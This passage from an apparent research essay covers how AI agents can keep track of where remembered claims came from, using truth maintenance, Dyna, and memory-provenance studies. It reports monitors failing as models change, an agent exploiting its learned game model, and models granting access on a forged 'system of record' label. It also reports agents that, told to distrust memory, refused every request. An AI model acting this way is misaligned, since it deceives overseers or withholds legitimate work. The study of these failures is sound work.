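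A developer could build the monitor into the system and train both together, so that the monitor adapts as the activations change. A built-in monitor that doesn't adapt can fail quickly. In one design, Liu and colleagues attached LoRA weights to the model to make the prediction. When they moved these weights from an early checkpoint to the final one, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

A monitor trained together with the system it checks can learn the same mistakes. Suppose the system makes 100 false claims, 60 of which come from old notes in its training data. A separately trained monitor that misses 10% of false claims lets 10 through. A monitor trained on the same notes accepts all 60 and misses 10% of the other 40, so it lets 64 through. A test on fresh claims wouldn't reveal the difference, because both monitors would miss 10% of the false ones.

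This danger is realistic, because a monitor that relied on the internal signs of falsity in Sutradhar and Roger's model would have failed just when the model began to accept falsehoods.

A monitor may also stop being reliable once it becomes a training target. Wehner and Fritz (2025) warned of this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, which explored using probes as a training signal.

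One reply to the worry about constant change comes from neuroscience. Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2017 that as mice repeated a familiar virtual maze over several weeks, individual neurons in the parietal cortex changed what they responded to, while the mice went on performing well. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Rule and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2020 and found that the drift was partly constrained in ways that helped a simple readout, but that a fixed readout still gradually got worse. Modest continuing adjustments were enough to compensate.

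In 2022 Rule and O'Leary described how neurons might make these adjustments without any outside error signal. A readout neuron has many overlapping inputs, and only some of them change at a time. The unchanged inputs keep its response roughly right, and it can use that response to adjust its connections to the inputs that changed.

So a monitor can in principle track a changing system by reading its internal state. But this kind of readout stays consistent with its own earlier classifications, which may have been wrong. If it wrongly classed "backup failed" as a fact yesterday, the same mechanism will help it repeat the error tomorrow. It also depends on gradual change, and a single round of finetuning may shift a model's activations too far for small corrections to compensate.

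The mice also had the advantage of being corrected, because a mouse that misjudged its location could miss its reward. Reality monitoring gets much less of this correction. For example, someone who wrongly remembers locking the door may never find out. A monitor that learns along with an agent would need its own source of correction, such as a set of claims with recorded origins that is kept out of the training data.

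## Recording where content came from instead of inferring it

The migration agent could have recorded the origin of "backup failed" when it wrote the note, since it could still read the word "suppose". A day later, a monitor could only try to infer the origin. Programs kept such records long before language models existed.

### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system is a program that records why another program holds each of its beliefs. In the version Jon Doyle described in 1979, each statement is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed) and has a list of justifications. A justification names other statements that must be in. It can also name statements that must be out, which allows defaults such as "the backup is good unless something shows that it failed". When a statement goes out, so does any statement that relied on it and has no other valid justification.

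Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that makes it easier to compare two possibilities or return to an earlier one. The system labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows, leaving out any that lead to a contradiction.

In the running example, the agent might make four assumptions:

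- F: the backup failed.
- A: the backup log is accurate.
- N: the network will run at its usual speed.
- P: the company still wants the old server left on for a week after a move.

| Statement | Reason for it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The database holds 2 terabytes | The agent measured it | { } (no assumptions) |
| The backup failed | F | {F} |
| The backup succeeded | The log entry and A | {A} |
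| A fresh copy would take three hours | The database's size and N | {N} |
| The agent must make a fresh copy first | The backup failed | {F} |
| The switch must wait three hours | The two statements above | {F, N} |
| The old server must stay on | The backup failed, or company policy | {F} or {P} |

The backup can't have both failed and succeeded, so the system records {F, A} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. It leaves the agent to choose which one to give up. The agent trusts the log, so it withdraws F and keeps A, N and P. A statement now holds if at least one set in its label contains only assumptions the agent still makes.

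The conclusions about needing a fresh copy and the three-hour delay no longer hold, because every set in their labels includes F. The estimate of how long a copy would take still holds, since it never depended on the failure. Company policy still requires the old server to stay on.

The system hasn't deleted anything, so if the operator discovers that the log came from a different server, the agent can drop A, restore F, and recover its earlier conclusions without working them out again. The label {F} also supplies the "if" that was missing from the agent's notes.

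These labels can take a lot of computation, since 20 assumptions allow over a million possible sets. The system also treats each statement as a symbol with no internal meaning and accepts every justification without checking it. If the agent misread the log, the system would carry that mistake into every conclusion that depended on it. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance".

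### Practising in an imagined world

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions. The software can distinguish real steps from imagined ones because it produced the imagined ones itself.

In Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991, the agent uses each real step to update both its estimates of which actions lead to reward and its model of the world. It then imagines steps in the model and uses them to update the action estimates with the same update rule. The imagined steps don't update the model, so they can change what the agent does but never count as evidence about the world. The migration agent had no rule separating imagination from evidence, and it wrote its supposition in the same notes as its observations.

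Even with that rule, a long imagined sequence can go badly wrong. If each prediction adds an error of at most δ, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most g, then after k steps:

error ≤ δ(1 + g + g² + … + g^(k−1))

With δ = 0.01, the limits are:

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 455 |

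Five imagined steps are fairly safe in all three cases, but 50 may be useless if small errors grow. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues therefore used short imagined sequences, sometimes a single step, that started from states the agent had actually visited. They stored real and imagined steps separately.

Another precaution is to train several models on the same real data and compare their predictions, which tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. MOReL, a 2020 method by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends an imagined sequence with a penalty when the predictions differ too much. Comparing predictions won't catch an error that all the models share, just as asking a language model the same question five times won't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

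A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can also learn to exploit errors in the model. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned imitation of the video game Doom. In some runs, it found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. An agent trained with the model's randomness turned almost off survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play. Training with more randomness lowered the imagined score to 918 but raised the real one to 1,092.

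More recent agents still need this comparison with the real environment. DreamerV3 (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) practises on short imagined sequences but keeps acting in the real environment and correcting its model. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned Minecraft from recordings of people playing and practised only inside its learned model. When the researchers tested it in the actual game, it obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts. This is impressive for an agent that had never played the real game, but the researchers could not have known the success rate from its imagined games alone. Similarly, in late 2025 Google DeepMind used a video model to predict how well different robot policies would perform, and compared the predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials.

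### Origin labels in an agent's memory

Language-model agents usually have less systematic records. Role markers show who wrote a message, and citations link a claim to a passage. For stored memories, a survey called *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording when the agent created or updated an entry, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence is still valid, and whether later observations replaced it. The migration agent's notes might then look like this:

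| | Supposition | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Backup failed | Backup succeeded |
| Source | The agent's own supposition | Backup log |
| Written | Monday, 10:05 | Monday, 10:40 |
| Evidence | None | Log entry from Sunday, 23:58 |
| Status | Replaced by the log entry | Current |

Memory products vary in how much they record about where their content came from. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), written by the makers of one such product, lists one rival that links each fact to its source and another that keeps no record of sources after it rewrites its log. These links are not hard to preserve. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that its memory design can trace every stored state back to the original observations, but the proof holds even if the generated summaries are false.

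Making the links complete is harder. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports an audit of 400 stored memories in which the cited passages were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in another. For about 60% of these, the missing support was elsewhere in the history. An operator who deleted every memory with inadequate citations would therefore lose more memories that the history supports than memories it doesn't.

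A memory can also distort the evidence it cites. In one example from the audit, the history said that a woman hoped to establish a sports academy, but the memory said she was building it. *MemGuard* (2026) has a category for a related error, "spurious inference stored", in which the system saves its own extrapolation as a memory.

### A revoked key

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recording what a memory is based on prevents mistakes. In the paper's simulated chats, an agent checks whether software is safe to publish and remembers the result. For example, a library passes because the model it uses passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Many sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key but says nothing about the library. The agent's memory that the library passed was true when it was written,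 but the library would now fail.

With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the objects that failed because of something they depended on. The researchers' system, Tether, adds to each remembered result a list of the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links and marks a result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. The share published fell to 0.3%, and the agent made 37% fewer checks than one that checked everything. Discarding all earlier results after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks.

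Tether's instructions also separate verified content from inference. The model that writes the memory may record a pass only if the checking tool returned one, not because it reasoned that the object should pass. The agent that later uses the memory doesn't see the links. When the researchers showed it the supporting records and let it draw its own conclusions, it published 2.6% of the failing objects. Enforcing the labels in code therefore worked better than relying on the model to interpret them.

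The method depends on having all the links. When the chats mentioned dependencies in a different session from the check, the share published rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on which came first. In that set of tests, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects with a complete chain and 40 of 81 with a gap in the chain. When a weaker model wrote the memory and acted on it, the share was 30% even when the chats stated dependencies alongside the checks.

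Other work supports this. The method in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every statement affected by a retraction when given the correct dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgments about dependencies lead to missed or unnecessary revisions. In a test in *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people supplied the links, and turning off the step that traces them raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that tracing the links improves answers.

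### When the agent ignores the label

Agents also sometimes ignore a label that is present and correct. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon added a note saying that a user's stored clearance was "recorded earlier, not reconciled". This cut Claude Sonnet's wrong decisions to grant access from 77% to 18%, but made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 72B. When the claim itself included the words "recorded but never verified", all five models granted almost no unauthorised requests. Similarly, in the warnings in training documents, a negation inside the sentence worked much better than a notice around it.

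The models were just as willing to grant access when the claim had a forged "system of record" label as when it had no label.

A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agents then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon gave them a reliable directory to check the memory against, all three models tested this way made every decision correctly. This suggests that a label is most useful when it prompts an agent to check something and the agent has a way to do so.

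### Checking an idea before storing it

A system can also check a claim before it enters memory. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) had a model rate how well the context supported a new claim, five times on a scale from 0 to 1, and stored the claim only if the average was at least 0.7. Zhang and Li planted false details in real conversations so that half of the candidate facts were wrong.

| Conversations | False facts kept out | True facts kept out | False share of stored facts |
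|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 35 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 34.1% |
| MSC | 19 of 41 | 3 of 41 | 36.7% |

The counts follow from the reported rates. The test may have been easier than ordinary use, because the researchers had already put the true facts in memory, where the check could find them. More thorough checking can also lead a system to reject valid memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports that the share of valid memories Gemma admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% when it had to verify four extra details, all of which were true.

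These checks test whether the conversation supports a claim. New ideas that an agent generates are harder to check, because they may not appear in any earlier text. Gwern Branwen's essay *LLM Daydreaming* proposes such an agent, which picks two items from memory at random when idle and looks for a surprising connection between them. A second model, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best ideas go back into memory, where they can become material for further ideas. Branwen suggests that this might help language models make discoveries, although most combinations would be worthless and the process might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use.

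None of the three scores measures truth. A false idea can be novel and coherent, and can seem useful until someone tries it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated ideas are sound, and the critic accepts 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest. It would store 16 sound ideas and 49 unsound ones, so about three-quarters of the stored ideas would be unsound. If the agent combined two of these at random, both would be sound about 6% of the time.

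The search may also find the critic's blind spots, much as the Doom agent found weaknesses in its imagined game. Branwen calls the process "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether an outside judge should review ideas before the system saves them. As an easier precaution, the agent could follow Dyna's example and store each idea as unchecked, along with the two items it came from. It could use the idea to decide what to investigate, but not as evidence for anything else. If one of the original items turned out to be false, the agent could find every idea that depended on it.

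This precaution would fail if a developer later trained the model on its whole memory. Training doesn't automatically carry labels into the weights, and even an explicit retraction may not keep the model from learning a claim. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that as training went on, models became more likely to recall facts they had invented, including facts they had retracted later in the same reasoning. Labels are more useful before training, when a developer can use them to leave out unchecked claims.

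### Why verification has to reach outside

A perfect record of origin still wouldn't show whether the backup is intact. The agent's weights, context and notes could be exactly the same whether the backup file is fine or a disk fault has damaged it since the agent read the log. Any process that uses only the agent's internal state must give the same answer, or the same probabilities, in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To do that, the agent has to examine something that differs between the two cases, such as the file. Wang and colleagues use a similar argument to show that an agent must sometimes repeat a check, however well it reasons.

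Mathematics is a partial exception because a system can establish a theorem by reasoning alone, and later events, such as a disk failure, can't make the theorem false. But a model rereading its own proof may repeat any mistake it made the first time, so a separate proof checker is still valuable.

A record of origin helps the agent decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Suppose one backup in 20 fails, so the odds that last night's succeeded are 19 to 1. If the log shows "success" for 99% of good backups and 5% of failed ones, reading "success" multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, which raises them to about 376 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. Rereading a note in which the agent only supposed that the backup succeeded should leave the odds unchanged, so the agent needs to know which kind of note it is reading.

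Content from outside isn't necessarily reliable either. The log might come from the wrong server, or the backup software might report success after saving an empty file. A better test is to restore the backup on a spare machine and compare it with the original database. The agent should then record what it tested, how and when, because the result doesn't show whether the next night's backup will work. The test takes time, and the agent can draft a schedule without it, but it can't safely delete the old database until the test is done.
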